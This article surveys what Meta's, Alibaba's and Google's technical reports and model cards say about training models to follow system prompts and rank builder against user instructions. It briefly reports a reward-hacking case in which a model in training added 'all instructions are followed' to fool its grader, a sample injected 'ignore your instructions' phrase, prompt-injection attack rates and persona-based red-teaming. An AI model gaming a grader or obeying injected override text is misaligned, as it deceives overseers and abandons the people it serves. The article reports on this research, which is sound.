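# What technical reports and model cards disclose about training models to follow system prompts

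## What are system prompts, steerability and instruction priority?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chat model receives before a conversation begins. It typically sets the assistant's persona, task and tone. Google calls these prompts "system instructions". The writer is usually a business, such as an online shop, that builds a product on another company's model, rather than the company that trained the model or the person chatting with it.

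So three parties shape a single reply. The model developer, such as Meta or Alibaba, trains the model. The application builder puts it into a product and writes the system prompt. The user types the questions. (In documents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, "developer" means the application builder, which can trip up a reader.)

The builder and the user usually want compatible things. When they don't, instruction priority is the rule for whose instruction prevails. A few developers publish such a rule. The developers of Llama, Qwen and Gemini have published much less, so to learn what they intended, outsiders mostly have to rely on passages in technical reports and model cards about training models to follow system prompts. Those passages are evidence, but of something slightly different from instruction priority.

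### How a conversation becomes one sequence

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts what comes next. It has no separate input for the application builder's instructions, so they have to go into the same sequence as the rest of the conversation. The chat template is the format for combining them.

The software starts with a list of messages, each labeled system, user or assistant. It writes a marker that opens the system turn, then the system prompt, then a marker that closes the turn. It formats the user's message and every later turn the same way, in order. Finally, it adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the sequence token by token until it produces a closing marker. When the user writes again, the software rebuilds the sequence with the new message at the end, so the system prompt is still at the start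 but further from where the model begins its reply.

The markers are usually reserved tokens that a user cannot produce by typing, so the model can in principle distinguish a real system turn from a user's imitation. But the usual architecture gives no extra weight to the text after a system marker, and an untrained network treats the marker like any other token. The model learns to follow that text if its training examples show replies that comply with it. If no example shows a user asking for the opposite of what the system text says, the model's response to such a conflict depends on how it generalizes from the other examples.

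*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 papers on system-level instructions, similarly cautions regulators that regulating the text of a prompt may not regulate the model's behavior, because training and context also affect how the model responds. The review counts an instruction as system-level if it persists across conversations, operates at a different privilege level, or serves to resolve conflicts between prompts. Because any one of these criteria is enough, an instruction that persists across conversations qualifies even if it has no priority over other instructions.

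### The stages of post-training

Post-training turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Five terms recur in the developers' reports.

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the developer collects conversations with good replies and trains the model to reproduce those replies.
- **Reward model:** a separate network that scores replies. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which a person, or another model, has picked the better of two answers.
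- **Rejection sampling:** the model generates several replies to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the best and throws the rest away. The survivors usually become new fine-tuning examples.
- **Preference optimization:** training on the comparisons themselves, so that the preferred reply becomes more probable and the rejected one less. The common "direct" form needs no separate reward model.
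- **Reinforcement learning:** the model generates replies, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

Developers combine these methods. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, a questionnaire about Gemini 2.5 that Google answered for an academic index, the company lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, and mentions reward models. The matching *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives four post-training stages for Qwen 3: a "cold start" on long worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, a stage that fuses thinking and non-thinking modes, and general reinforcement learning. For the fusion stage, Alibaba used rejection sampling to produce reasoning examples from the model's own output.

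Training data at any of these stages can include system prompts, and a person or an automated process then has to judge which reply is good. This involves a decision about priority only if the system prompt and the user disagree in the example, but in that case the decision is made even if nobody wrote the principle down.

### A shop assistant that answers only in French

Developers often call the result of this training steerability, meaning how readily instructions change a model's tone, format, persona or task. The word covers several abilities. To see how they differ, suppose an online shop builds an assistant and writes "Answer only in French" in the system prompt.

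A user asks whether a pair of boots is waterproof and says nothing about language. The model answers in French. This is system-prompt adherence, the reliability with which a model does what its system prompt demands, and here it operates in a compatible case: the shop gets its French and the user gets an answer about boots. (A user who writes the question in English muddies things slightly, since the choice of language hints at a preference. Still, nobody has made a request that a French answer would break.)

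Persistence is whether the model still answers in French twenty turns later, after the conversation has covered sizes, delivery times and a lost parcel without mentioning language. The instruction is now far back in the sequence, and a model that followed it at first may drift. That would be a failure of reliability over distance, since no one has challenged the shop's authority and the user's messages are still compatible with the instruction.

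Now the user asks for an answer in English. This is a conflict case, because answering in English or in both languages breaks the system prompt's instruction to use only French, while answering only in French denies the user's request. Both parties have a reasonable claim. The shop may have staff who check transcripts and read only French. The user may not read French at all, in which case a French reply about waterproof boots helps neither the user nor the shop. A model can't resolve this by getting better at following instructions, because it can't follow both.

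High scores for following the system prompt, or for continuing to follow it over a long conversation, do not by themselves show which instruction a model will follow when two conflict. If the system prompt asks for French, a model that has learned to put the system prompt first will answer a question about boots in French, and so will a model that has learned to follow the most recent instruction. Both will still be answering in French at turn twenty, and they will differ only if the user asks for English. It therefore matters a great deal whether a developer's training data included such conflicts.

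### What an explicit ranking looks like

OpenAI's Model Spec is an example of the kind of information that is missing. It is a behavioral specification, a published document on how a model should behave, including how it should rank instructions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies, puts the spec at about 28,000 words and describes its order of authority. Root rules come first, and no one can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by the application builder's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that even an implicit cue can override. Untrusted text has no authority. Within one level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and later instructions override earlier ones.

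In the shop example, the instruction to answer only in French has the builder's authority and the request for English has the user's, so the model should answer in French. A user who asks first for a short answer and then for a long one should get the long one, since both requests have the same authority and the later one takes precedence. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also asks for attention to the "letter and spirit" of the higher instruction, so the model could answer in English if the builder wrote "only in French" but meant "in French unless someone asks".

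OpenAI also tests cases with this structure. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes one in which the builder has set up a bot that must always answer with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. The model passes only if it writes a single haiku. Across the suite of 596 prompts, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The prompts are everyday rather than adversarial and cover honesty, style, safety and much else, so these figures don't measure how often models follow the builder when the builder and user conflict.

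A model's behavior can differ from its developer's published rules. OpenAI gives several reasons: training may lag behind the document, may accidentally teach the opposite, cannot cover every situation, and may generalize in unintended ways. A specification is therefore good evidence of what a developer intended but weaker evidence of what its model does. Without a specification, readers have to infer the developer's intentions too.

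### Technical reports and model cards

The evidence for that inference comes from the developers. A technical report is a paper in which a developer's staff describe how they built a model and how well it performs, mainly for other researchers and engineers. The Qwen 3 report, for instance, describes 36 trillion tokens of pretraining data in 119 languages and dialects before it discusses post-training.

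A model card is a shorter document, also written by the developer, that explains what a model is and where it performs poorly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that its purpose is to provide "essential information", including known limitations, mitigations and safety performance. By May 2026, the company had changed this wording in its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) to "essential, summarized information" for developers.

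Technical reports and model cards are not meant to rank instructions. A team writing a technical report has good reason to mention that its model follows system prompts well, because that is a selling point, but little reason to explain which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. If a report doesn't mention priority, that is only weak evidence that the developer had no rule, since the rule might be in internal guidelines.

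### Who had no full specification in December 2026

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) listed no detailed specification for Llama, Gemini or Qwen3-Max, or for the models of xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The 2026 index, with evidence up to June 3, found the same for newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, and added Mistral Large 3 to the list. The institute does not count internal training documents or brief high-level descriptions, such as a paragraph in a technical report, so a company listed without a detailed specification may still have disclosed something.

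In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (August 13, 2026), the legal writers McMullan and Frazier similarly found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published stand-alone documents of this kind. They excluded Meta's acceptable-use policy, Google's app guidelines and xAI's published system prompts, though they thought a reader could assemble the core of a specification for Google from scattered company documents.

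That is the latest dated survey, so the account here of the position in December 2026 is partly an extrapolation from it. Microsoft has since published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google's main safety publication of the autumn, describes safeguards and risk assessments and is not a specification. The August findings therefore probably still hold for Google and Alibaba.

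Meta has committed to publishing a model spec that covers, among other things, intended instruction following, but it is unclear whether the spec had come out by December. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* includes tests of adherence to "alignment principles" and of compliance when principles conflict, so the company evidently has such principles. Even if published, the spec would describe Muse and would be poor evidence of what Meta intended when it trained Llama.

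Developers may also have rankings that the public cannot read. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act, requires signatories to report to the EU's AI Office how they intend a model to prioritize different kinds of principles and instructions. They have no general duty to publish that report in full. Google has signed the code, so it could have given the AI Office a priority rule that does not appear on its website. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba has taken no public stance.

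### What the transparency index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure in finer detail. This third edition of the index scores 13 companies on what they reveal. Google wrote its own submission, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), while the index team compiled Alibaba's from public material. Four of the indicators concern intended behavior.

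| Does the company disclose… | Google (Gemini 2.5) | Alibaba (Qwen 3) |
|---|---|---|
| permitted, restricted or prohibited behaviors? | 1 | 0 |
| desired characteristics of responses? | 1 | 1 |
| a default system prompt? | 0 | 0 |
| its instructions to people who create training data? | 0 | 0 |

Developers needed to disclose little to earn a point in the second row. Alibaba earned its point with a sentence about improving helpfulness, engagement and style on open-ended queries. Google earned its point partly with two principles from the Gemini 2.5 technical report, "Help the user" and "Assume good intent". Google's explanation of "Help the user" covers when to refuse a request under its safety policies and does not mention a system prompt, so the principle should not be read as ranking the user first. None of the four indicators covers whose instruction should prevail.

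Open weights, meaning model files that anyone can download, do not make up for what developers leave undisclosed. Developers who release them scored better as a group in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half.

The zeros in the last row may matter most. OpenAI gives the Model Spec to the people who label its preference data, so they are instructed to follow the same ranking that it publishes. Any instruction from Google or Alibaba to its annotators about whether the French shop assistant should switch to English would be in similar documents, which neither company has released.

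## What do Meta's Llama reports say about training models to follow system prompts?

Meta's passages on Llama describe how it trained models to follow a system prompt, but they don't rank the system prompt against the user's requests. The first disclosure about this training, in 2023, concerns a chat model that repeatedly stopped following its instructions. The latest, in 2026, ranks whose instructions take priority, but it covers Muse, a newer family of models.

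### Ghost Attention in Llama 2

Some instructions should hold for a whole conversation, such as a request to answer briefly or to play a historical figure. Early versions of Llama 2's chat model dropped such instructions after a few turns. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers describe a remedy they called Ghost Attention, a way of building fine-tuning examples so that the model acts as if someone kept repeating the instruction. It works like this:

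1. Take an existing conversation of several turns and choose an instruction, such as "act as Napoleon".
2. Attach the instruction to every user message, and have the latest version of the model write a reply. With a reminder in every message, it has little chance to forget.
3. Delete the instruction everywhere except in the first turn, but keep the reply.
4. Fine-tune the model to give that reply in the edited conversation.

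The assistant's earlier messages may not fit the instruction, and training on them could teach the model to ignore it. Meta therefore set the training loss to zero for everything before the final reply, so the model learned only from that reply.

Each instruction specified a hobby, a language to speak, or a public figure to imitate. Meta used Llama 2-Chat to generate the lists of hobbies and figures, so that the model would not be told to imitate someone absent from its training data. Meta then combined the instructions at random and shortened half of them, for instance to "Figure: Napoleon".

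Human evaluators tested Ghost Attention by giving the model a persona or a hobby at the start of a conversation and later asking about it, with questions such as "What is your name?" Without Ghost Attention, the model answered correctly 100% of the time at turn 2, 10% at turn 4 and 0% at turn 6. With it, the model scored 100% at every turn they checked, up to turn 20. The difference is large, but Meta doesn't give the number of conversations, and the questions are easy. The evaluators also didn't test instructions about which language to use, like the one from the shop that wants only French. For instructions absent from the training data, such as answering only in haiku, Meta gives individual examples but no score.

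None of this involves a conflict between the system prompt and the user. The evaluators asked the model playing Napoleon for its name, but didn't ask it to drop the persona. And because Meta attached each instruction to the user's own messages, the training examples hardly distinguish whoever wrote the instruction from the user. Some of the original conversations may by chance have contained a request at odds with the instruction, which could have taught the model to stick with the instruction from the first turn, but Meta doesn't mention looking for such cases. Meta suggests teaching the model to change its system message partway through a conversation as a possible next step, so the training data evidently didn't cover even that.

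Meta trained Llama 2 with one explicit rule for ranking safety against helpfulness. Two reward models scored each reply, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Training used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as a safety prompt or if that score fell below 0.15, and otherwise used the helpfulness score. The section on Ghost Attention gives no comparable rule for ranking a system prompt against a user's instructions.

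### Steerability in the Llama 3 report

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gave steerability its own section (4.3.7), which contains a definition, a paragraph on data, one example and a sentence on training. Meta defines steerability as the ability to direct a model's actions and outcomes to "meet developer and user specifications", where "developer" means the application builder. The definition assumes that one reply can satisfy both parties and doesn't cover cases where it can't. Meta wanted Llama 3 to adapt as readily as possible to any product built on it, and focused on system prompts that set length, format, tone or persona. The makers of Salamandra, another model family, later reused some of Meta's wording.

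To create the data, annotators wrote their own system prompts and then chatted with the models, judging how consistently they followed the prompt over the conversation. According to the report's general account of preference data, two different models replied at each turn, and the annotator picked the better reply and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale. Annotators could also edit the better reply. Meta then split each conversation into one example per turn and discarded pairs whose replies were too close in quality. If one reply kept the persona set by the system prompt and the other dropped it, the annotator could therefore penalize the lapse at the turn where it happened.

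Meta used these steerability preferences in reward modeling, rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). Because the reward model was trained on them, it should have scored replies higher when they followed the system prompt. Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 replies per prompt and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies supplied much of the fine-tuning data. For DPO, Meta mainly used the most recent comparisons.

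Meta ran six rounds of post-training and collected new annotations in each, so an annotator's choice between two replies could influence the finished model in several ways. If an annotator wrote a system prompt demanding French and then, playing the user, asked for English, the choice between a French reply and an English one would have taught the model which instruction takes priority. The section doesn't show whether annotators did this, or which reply Meta told them to favor. They may not have done it often, since the same person wrote the system prompt and played the user, and had little reason to write conflicting instructions.

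Meta also doesn't say how much steerability data it used. It reports that general English made up 81.99% of its preference comparisons, in conversations averaging 4.1 turns, but that category includes knowledge questions and exercises in precise instruction-following as well as the steerability samples. In the fine-tuning data, general English examples average 6.3 turns, which is long enough for some forgetting to show but well short of the 20 turns in the Llama 2 test.

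### The meal-planning prompt

The section's only example is a system prompt of about 220 words for a cheerful chatbot that plans meals for a family of seven. The chatbot is supposed to plan two or three days at a time, depending on what the user specifies, and to assume three if the user doesn't say.

If the user asks for two days, a model that always puts the system prompt first will plan two, because the system prompt lets the user choose the number. A model that always puts the user first will do the same. If the user gives no number, both models will plan the default three. An annotator comparing their replies would see no difference on this point, so the preference data would contain no information about whether the system prompt or the user takes priority.

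Much of the prompt leaves decisions to the user in the same way. The chatbot has to ask whether the user approves of the plan and offer substitutes for food the family dislikes. If the user is short of ideas, it should ask where they would most like to go on vacation and suggest meals from there. These instructions still take some skill to follow. Even when the user asks for nothing that conflicts with the prompt, the model could fail to wait for approval before writing the grocery list, plan leftovers into the second day, keep weekday meals quick or ask about coffee.

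A request for a full week would be different, because the system prompt doesn't allow seven days at a time. The model could still plan three days and offer to continue. It would have to choose between the user and the system prompt only if the user insisted on all seven days in one reply, and the prompt doesn't cover that case. Annotators may well have tried such requests, with this prompt or others, and one printed example can't rule that out. But the example does show the sort of ability Meta had in mind, which is following long, exacting instructions.

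### What Meta tested in Llama 3

Meta reports no steerability score among Llama 3's benchmarks, human evaluations or safety tests. The nearest benchmark is IFEval, a set of about 500 instructions that software can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". The largest Llama 3 model scored 88.6 on it, but IFEval has no system prompts and only one turn per conversation. For the human evaluations, Meta collected about 7,000 prompts, including conversations of 2 to 11 turns, and sorted them into categories for language, reasoning and coding, with no category for system prompts.

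Those parts of the report don't give a general rule for conflicts between builder and user either. The closest passage is about web search and other core tools, which a builder can switch on or off in the system prompt. Meta varied the system prompts in its synthetic data to teach the model to use tools only when they were active. Meta therefore trained the model to leave that choice to the builder, even when a search would have helped the user. But the builder's and user's instructions don't conflict here, because a user who asks about yesterday's news hasn't told the model to search.

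Meta also ran a prompt-injection benchmark, which tests whether attackers can use text to make a model abandon its instructions. Attacks on the largest model succeeded 21.7% of the time. Meta treats this as a weakness, so it clearly wanted the model to keep following some instructions despite some attempts to override them. But resisting an attacker is different from refusing an ordinary request, such as a customer asking for an answer in English.

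Meta's safety tests show a limit on steerability. Its red team, the people who attack a model to find its faults, could draw out forbidden content by giving the model a persona with harmful traits. The steerability data had trained the model to play personas, but Meta counted these replies as violations, which means it wanted its safety policies to hold whatever persona the model was playing. This leaves open how the builder's instructions rank against the user's.

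### System prompts as a way of producing data

The Llama 3 report also describes using system prompts to shape training data. In later rounds of rejection sampling, Meta added system prompts to get replies with the tone, style or format it wanted. For programming questions, the prompts steered the model toward readable, thorough and well-documented code. In one example, a function that counts the ways to climb a staircase has comments, clearer variable names and lower memory use when the model is given such a prompt. Meta similarly used specialized prompts to improve the format and readability of non-English replies.

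Meta used these prompts to get better replies to train on, but doesn't say whether it kept the prompts in the training examples. If it removed them, as it removed the repeated instruction in Ghost Attention, the model learned to comment its code even for people who hadn't asked for comments. If it kept them, the examples also gave the model some practice in following system prompts. In either case, Meta was applying its own idea of a good reply, and the report describes no user arguing for fewer comments. So when an account of training mentions "system prompts", it isn't necessarily describing how a model was taught to obey application builders.

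### Llama 4 and the AdvancedIF benchmark

Public information about Llama 4 comes more from model cards and announcements. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's public materials, takes most of its benchmark figures from the cards and treats the comparative claims in the release announcement as marketing. The only information about training with system prompts is secondhand. According to a summary on the site of Puter, a developer platform, Meta sampled a variety of system instructions during reinforcement learning for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model of the family. The summary doesn't describe what users asked for in the training examples.

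Meta gives more detail on how to use a system prompt. Its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* includes a suggested system prompt for Llama 4 that builders can customize. Meta recommends a good system prompt to reduce needless refusals and "preachy" language. The suggested prompt describes a confident companion who notices when someone only wants chit-chat, humor or a chance to vent. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Willison quotes another of its instructions, never to "lecture people to be nicer or more inclusive". This system prompt mostly asks the model to give users what they want, so the builder and the user again want the same thing.

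In the Llama 4 card, which Microsoft reproduces in its catalog entry *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta also asks builders to deploy separate protections such as Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, leaving them part of the work of keeping a product safe.

In late 2025, researchers mostly at Meta published *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which measures steerability directly. It contains 1,645 test conversations, including 507 that concern system prompts and average 11 turns. Human experts wrote the prompts and, for each conversation, a rubric of about ten yes-or-no criteria for the final reply. The system prompts set things like tone, length, language, safety limits and product settings such as voice or tool use. To make the set hard, the experts kept only conversations in which a model had failed at the last turn. OpenAI's o3-mini checks each criterion, and a reply passes only if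 it meets them all.

| Model | Single-turn instructions | System prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 59.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60.7% | 42.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, after extra training | 66.4% | 51.5% |

The scores for the GPT, Gemini and Claude models are from their "thinking" modes, and all of these models are now old. Maverick's 42.4% understates how often it meets individual criteria. A model that met each of ten criteria independently 92% of the time would meet all ten only about 43% of the time, though this is a rough guide because real criteria aren't independent. The rubrics for system prompts average 9.8 criteria, compared with 7.4 for single-turn instructions, which probably accounts for part of the gap between the columns.

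The extra training in the last row also used rubrics. He et al. fine-tuned one copy of Maverick to write rubrics for new prompts and another to grade replies. The model in training received a reward of 1 if its reply met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Early on, it learned to add lines such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader, so the researchers added a criterion against such padding. The score on system prompts rose by 9 points, compared with 4 when they gave partial credit. This is good evidence that training can improve adherence to system prompts, although the paper presents it as an experiment, not the recipe for a released Llama model.

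The benchmark shows much less about conflicts between instructions. Its designers specify that in one multi-turn category, no later instruction contradicts those in the first turn. They state no such condition for system prompts, and the system-prompt safety items deal with adversarial attacks, so some conflicts probably occur. But the person who wrote each conversation also wrote its rubric, and would have settled any conflict by their own judgment, without a published rule.

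Under all-or-nothing rewards, no reply could pass a rubric that required both the French-only reply the shop wanted and the English-only reply the user wanted. Every attempt would earn 0, so the model would learn nothing about which party to prefer. It could learn a priority only if the rubric left out one side's demand, and in this experiment another model wrote the rubrics.

Later users of the benchmark haven't always run the system-prompt part. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), for example, evaluates models only on the single-turn category.

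### The order of priority for Muse

In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model of the Muse family. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* contains the kind of statement that is missing from the Llama passages. Meta writes that it trains its models to prioritize instructions in this order:

1. Meta's own policies and system instructions.
2. Instructions from the developer, meaning the application builder.
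3. Instructions from the user.
4. Text from the environment, such as tool results and documents.

Under this order, the shop assistant should keep answering in French when the user asks for English, and the meal planner should decline to plan seven days at once. If a recipe website contains the words "ignore your instructions", the planner should carry on as before.

The "system instructions" at the top of the list are Meta's, so a shop's system prompt would belong on the second level. This is consistent with Meta's guide to the Muse programming interface, where Meta recommends that builders use a "developer" message rather than a "system" message for tone, format and standing rules.

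Meta also tested how well Muse Spark follows this priority order, using IHEval, a benchmark in which instructions from different levels conflict. Muse Spark's adherence score was 80.3%, compared with 82.3% for GPT-5.4, 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 86.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score averages conflicts between user and builder with conflicts between user and tool output, so it doesn't show how often Muse Spark sided with the builder. The report discusses steerability separately from the priority order, and says Meta intends system prompts to be able to change properties such as style and personality. At the time, Meta offered the model only in its own products, with no interface for outside builders, so these system prompts were Meta's own.

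In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and opened it to outside developers, which made the second level of the instruction hierarchy much more important in practice. Meta's scorecards for the model include no instruction-hierarchy result, but they do show progress on the lowest level. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time, down from 11.9% for the original Muse Spark.

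The way Meta trained Muse is weak evidence of how it trained Llama. In describing the Muse order, Meta writes "our models", which could include Llama, and credits the idea to a 2024 paper on instruction hierarchies by Wallace and colleagues. The Llama 3 report appears to cite the same paper in its passage on tool safety, so the Llama team probably knew of the idea. But the report's steerability section doesn't mention it, and the team could have known of the idea without training Llama on it. Meta also announced that before Muse Spark it had spent nine months rebuilding its AI development from the ground up, including how it curates data (Fortune, 2026).

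The question still matters in practice because Meta has not withdrawn the older models. In August 2026, its developer site listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 alongside Muse Spark 1.3.

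## What do Alibaba's Qwen reports say about system prompts and role-play?

Alibaba's Qwen reports contain one explicit rule for contradictory instructions, introduced with Qwen3 in 2025, but no order of priority like the one Meta published for Muse. The rule covers a single setting, and in the training Alibaba describes, the contradictory instructions all come from the user. The reports before Qwen3 mostly discuss playing a character and performing steadily under many different system prompts.

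### The first Qwen models

According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Alibaba formatted the fine-tuning conversations for its first Qwen models in the style of ChatML, an OpenAI chat template, so that the model could distinguish "system setup" from the user's messages and its own. Alibaba also masked the training loss on system and user text, so the model learned only from the replies.

With this masking, a system prompt can affect training only through the reply that follows it. To learn to follow an instruction such as a shop's request to reply only in French, the model needs examples that pair varied system prompts with replies that comply with them. Alibaba's main account of the fine-tuning data describes human-style conversations and examples about safety, but doesn't mention any examples of this kind. For the reward model, annotators scored replies under a "standard annotation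 guideline", but Alibaba doesn't give its contents there.

Alibaba said more about the purpose of system prompts on the model card for the larger Qwen-72B, which lists four uses: role-play, changing the style of language, setting a task and setting behavior. All four are ways for a builder to customize an assistant, and none requires the builder and the user to disagree.

The evidence on how Alibaba trained these abilities is incomplete. According to Mintlify's *system prompts*, a page of Qwen documentation that may be unofficial, Alibaba specifically trained Qwen-72B-Chat and Qwen-1.8B-Chat for system prompts, while its other chat models had only basic support. The page is a weak source, and the 2023 report can't confirm its claim about the 72B model because the largest model in that report had 14 billion parameters.

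*Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu et al., 2024), a paper by Alibaba's own researchers, gives firmer evidence that the company trained the early chat models to play roles. The researchers needed a baseline without role-play training for their experiment, so they used special versions of four Qwen chat models that lacked the role-play fine-tuning of the public versions.

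### Role-play data from Wikipedia

The experiment tested a method called Ditto, which Alibaba then cited in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) when describing its role-play data. The idea behind Ditto is that a language model has already read a great deal about well-known characters, so with a little help it can write its own training examples:

1. Collect profiles. The researchers took descriptions of 3,902 characters from Wikidata and Wikipedia.
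2. Write questions. They gave a Qwen model the profiles of two characters and asked for questions that one could answer and the other couldn't. Alice, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, might get a question about the Cheshire Cat and another about the cartoon *Family Guy*.
3. Write answers. The model saw the character's full profile along with each question, and replied in the character's voice. It could look facts up instead of having to recall them.
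4. Remove the profile. The training example kept the question and the answer, but only a very brief introduction of the character.
5. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

Ghost Attention, Meta's method for Llama 2, also generated replies with extra help and then deleted the help. In Ditto's published pseudocode, each conversation opens with a system entry for the character. A model trained this way therefore practices taking its identity from the system text.

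Lu and colleagues tested the result on 100 new characters, in conversations of about five turns, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They measured whether the judge could pick out the character from four options, how well the replies matched known facts about the character on a scale of 1 to 10, and whether the model turned down questions that the character couldn't have answered.

| Model | Identity | Knowledge | Turning down questions |
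|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat without role-play training | 52% | 3.87 | 70% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat with Ditto | 82% | 4.97 | 76% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat without role-play training | 54% | 4.92 | 67% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat with Ditto | 90% | 6.64 | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 7.62 | 85% |

The large gain in identity puts the 72B model ahead of GPT-4 on that measure, though not on the other two. Models also learned from a weaker model's examples to keep an identity, but their knowledge of a character depended much more on what they already knew. So it seems fairly easy to teach a model to stay in character.

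The third measure comes closest to testing a conflict between the system prompt and the user. In one example, someone asks a model playing Harry Potter how to implement quicksort, a sorting algorithm, in Python. The method favors a reply in which Harry doesn't know what Python is over one that provides working code. Lu and colleagues value such refusals because they make the role-play more immersive, and they describe role-play as something users set up by defining characters they want to talk to. The person asking about quicksort is therefore presumably the person who chose Harry Potter, so the example doesn't show the system prompt overriding the user's wishes. None of the three measures covers a real conflict, in which the user would tell the model to stop playing Harry and write the code.

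Alibaba doesn't mention system prompts in its account of Qwen2's post-training. It lists role-play as one of several skills covered by more than 500,000 fine-tuning examples, but doesn't say how many of them involve it. The company wanted to use as little human annotation as possible, so models wrote much of the data. Alibaba also compiled what it calls a constitution dataset, which lists principles to follow and things to avoid. Models wrote some replies that complied with these principles and some that didn't, and these served as good and bad examples for training. The principles could include a rule about builders and users, but Alibaba doesn't publish them and gives only "safety and values" as examples of what they cover.

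### Robust System Instruction in Qwen2.5

The next report, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2025), gives system prompts their own two-sentence entry in a list of improvements to fine-tuning. Alibaba names "robust system instruction" as one of the areas where the previous model had shown limitations. It says that it constructed "hundreds of general system prompts" to make the prompts in post-training more diverse, "ensuring consistency between system prompts and conversations", and that evaluations with different system prompts showed good performance and reduced variance.

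Hundreds of prompts is a small number for a fine-tuning set of over a million examples. For illustration, if every example had used one of 500 prompts, each prompt would have appeared about 2,000 times, but Alibaba doesn't say how many examples had a system prompt. The word "general" also suggests that each prompt could be used in many conversations, unlike the long meal-planning prompt that Meta printed for Llama 3.

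The phrase about consistency matters most for instruction priority, but it is ambiguous. It could mean that Alibaba made sure the replies complied with the system prompt. In that case, if any user in the data asked the French-only shop assistant for English, the model would have learned to keep answering in French. Or it could mean that Alibaba paired each system prompt only with conversations that suited it, so a French-only prompt would never have appeared above a request for English. The second reading seems somewhat more natural, since the phrase follows a remark about adding general prompts to the data, but the wording allows either.

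The claim about variance is less informative than it looks. Variance here presumably means how much a model's score changes with the system prompt. Suppose a model scores 80, 70 and 60 on the same test under three system prompts, and 72, 70 and 68 after more training. The average is still 70, but the variance has fallen from about 67 to about 3. A developer would welcome this, because an instruction to be cheerful shouldn't make a model worse at arithmetic.

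But a model that ignored system prompts completely would do even better on this measure, because its score would hardly change from one prompt to another. To show that the model is robust and isn't just ignoring the prompt, one would also need to know whether its replies became cheerful when it was told to be cheerful. Alibaba may have checked this, but it reports only that performance stayed good.

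Alibaba gives no figures for any of it. A reader would need to know at least:

- which system prompts Alibaba tested, and how many
- which tasks it ran under them
- the average score and the variance, for both Qwen2 and Qwen2.5
- which sizes of model it tested.

The only source Alibaba cites for the claim is the Ditto paper, which has no results for Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues published it about a year before the Qwen2.5 report and tested first-generation Qwen models. They varied the character but didn't measure how much scores on the same task changed under different system prompts. Most likely, Alibaba ran Ditto's role-play test, or something like it, on Qwen2.5 and cited the paper for the method. If so, "good performance" would mean keeping an identity, knowing facts about the character and turning down unsuitable questions.

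The benchmarks Alibaba reports don't measure how well the models follow system prompts either. The 72B model's IFEval score rose from 77.6 in Qwen2 to 84.1 in Qwen2.5, but IFEval has no system prompts.

The Qwen2.5 model card similarly says that the models are more resilient to the diversity of system prompts, which improves role-play and condition-setting for chatbots. That purpose, which the technical report leaves out, makes the claim sound more like one about adherence, because a condition is useful only if the chatbot follows it. The card gives no measurements, however, and a model that handles many kinds of system prompt may not keep following one when a user objects to it.

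### The labeling criteria for Qwen2.5's reward model

If Qwen2.5's training did include conflicts, someone or something had to decide which reply was better. Alibaba used both human and automated labeling to compare replies, and it lists six criteria:

- **Truthfulness:** the reply is accurate and reflects the context and instructions provided.
- **Helpfulness:** it deals with the user's query effectively and follows the given instructions precisely.
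- **Conciseness:** it is to the point.
- **Relevance:** every part relates to the user's query, the dialogue history and the assistant's context, and the reply suits the user's needs and expectations.
- **Harmlessness:** it avoids content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behavior.
- **Debiasing:** it is free of bias, for instance about gender, race, nationality or politics.

None of these criteria ranks the system prompt against the user. If a shop's system prompt requires French and a customer asks for English, two annotators could apply the criteria correctly and choose different replies. One could choose the English reply because it suits the user's needs, while the other could choose the French reply because it follows the given instructions precisely, if the system prompt counts as one of them.

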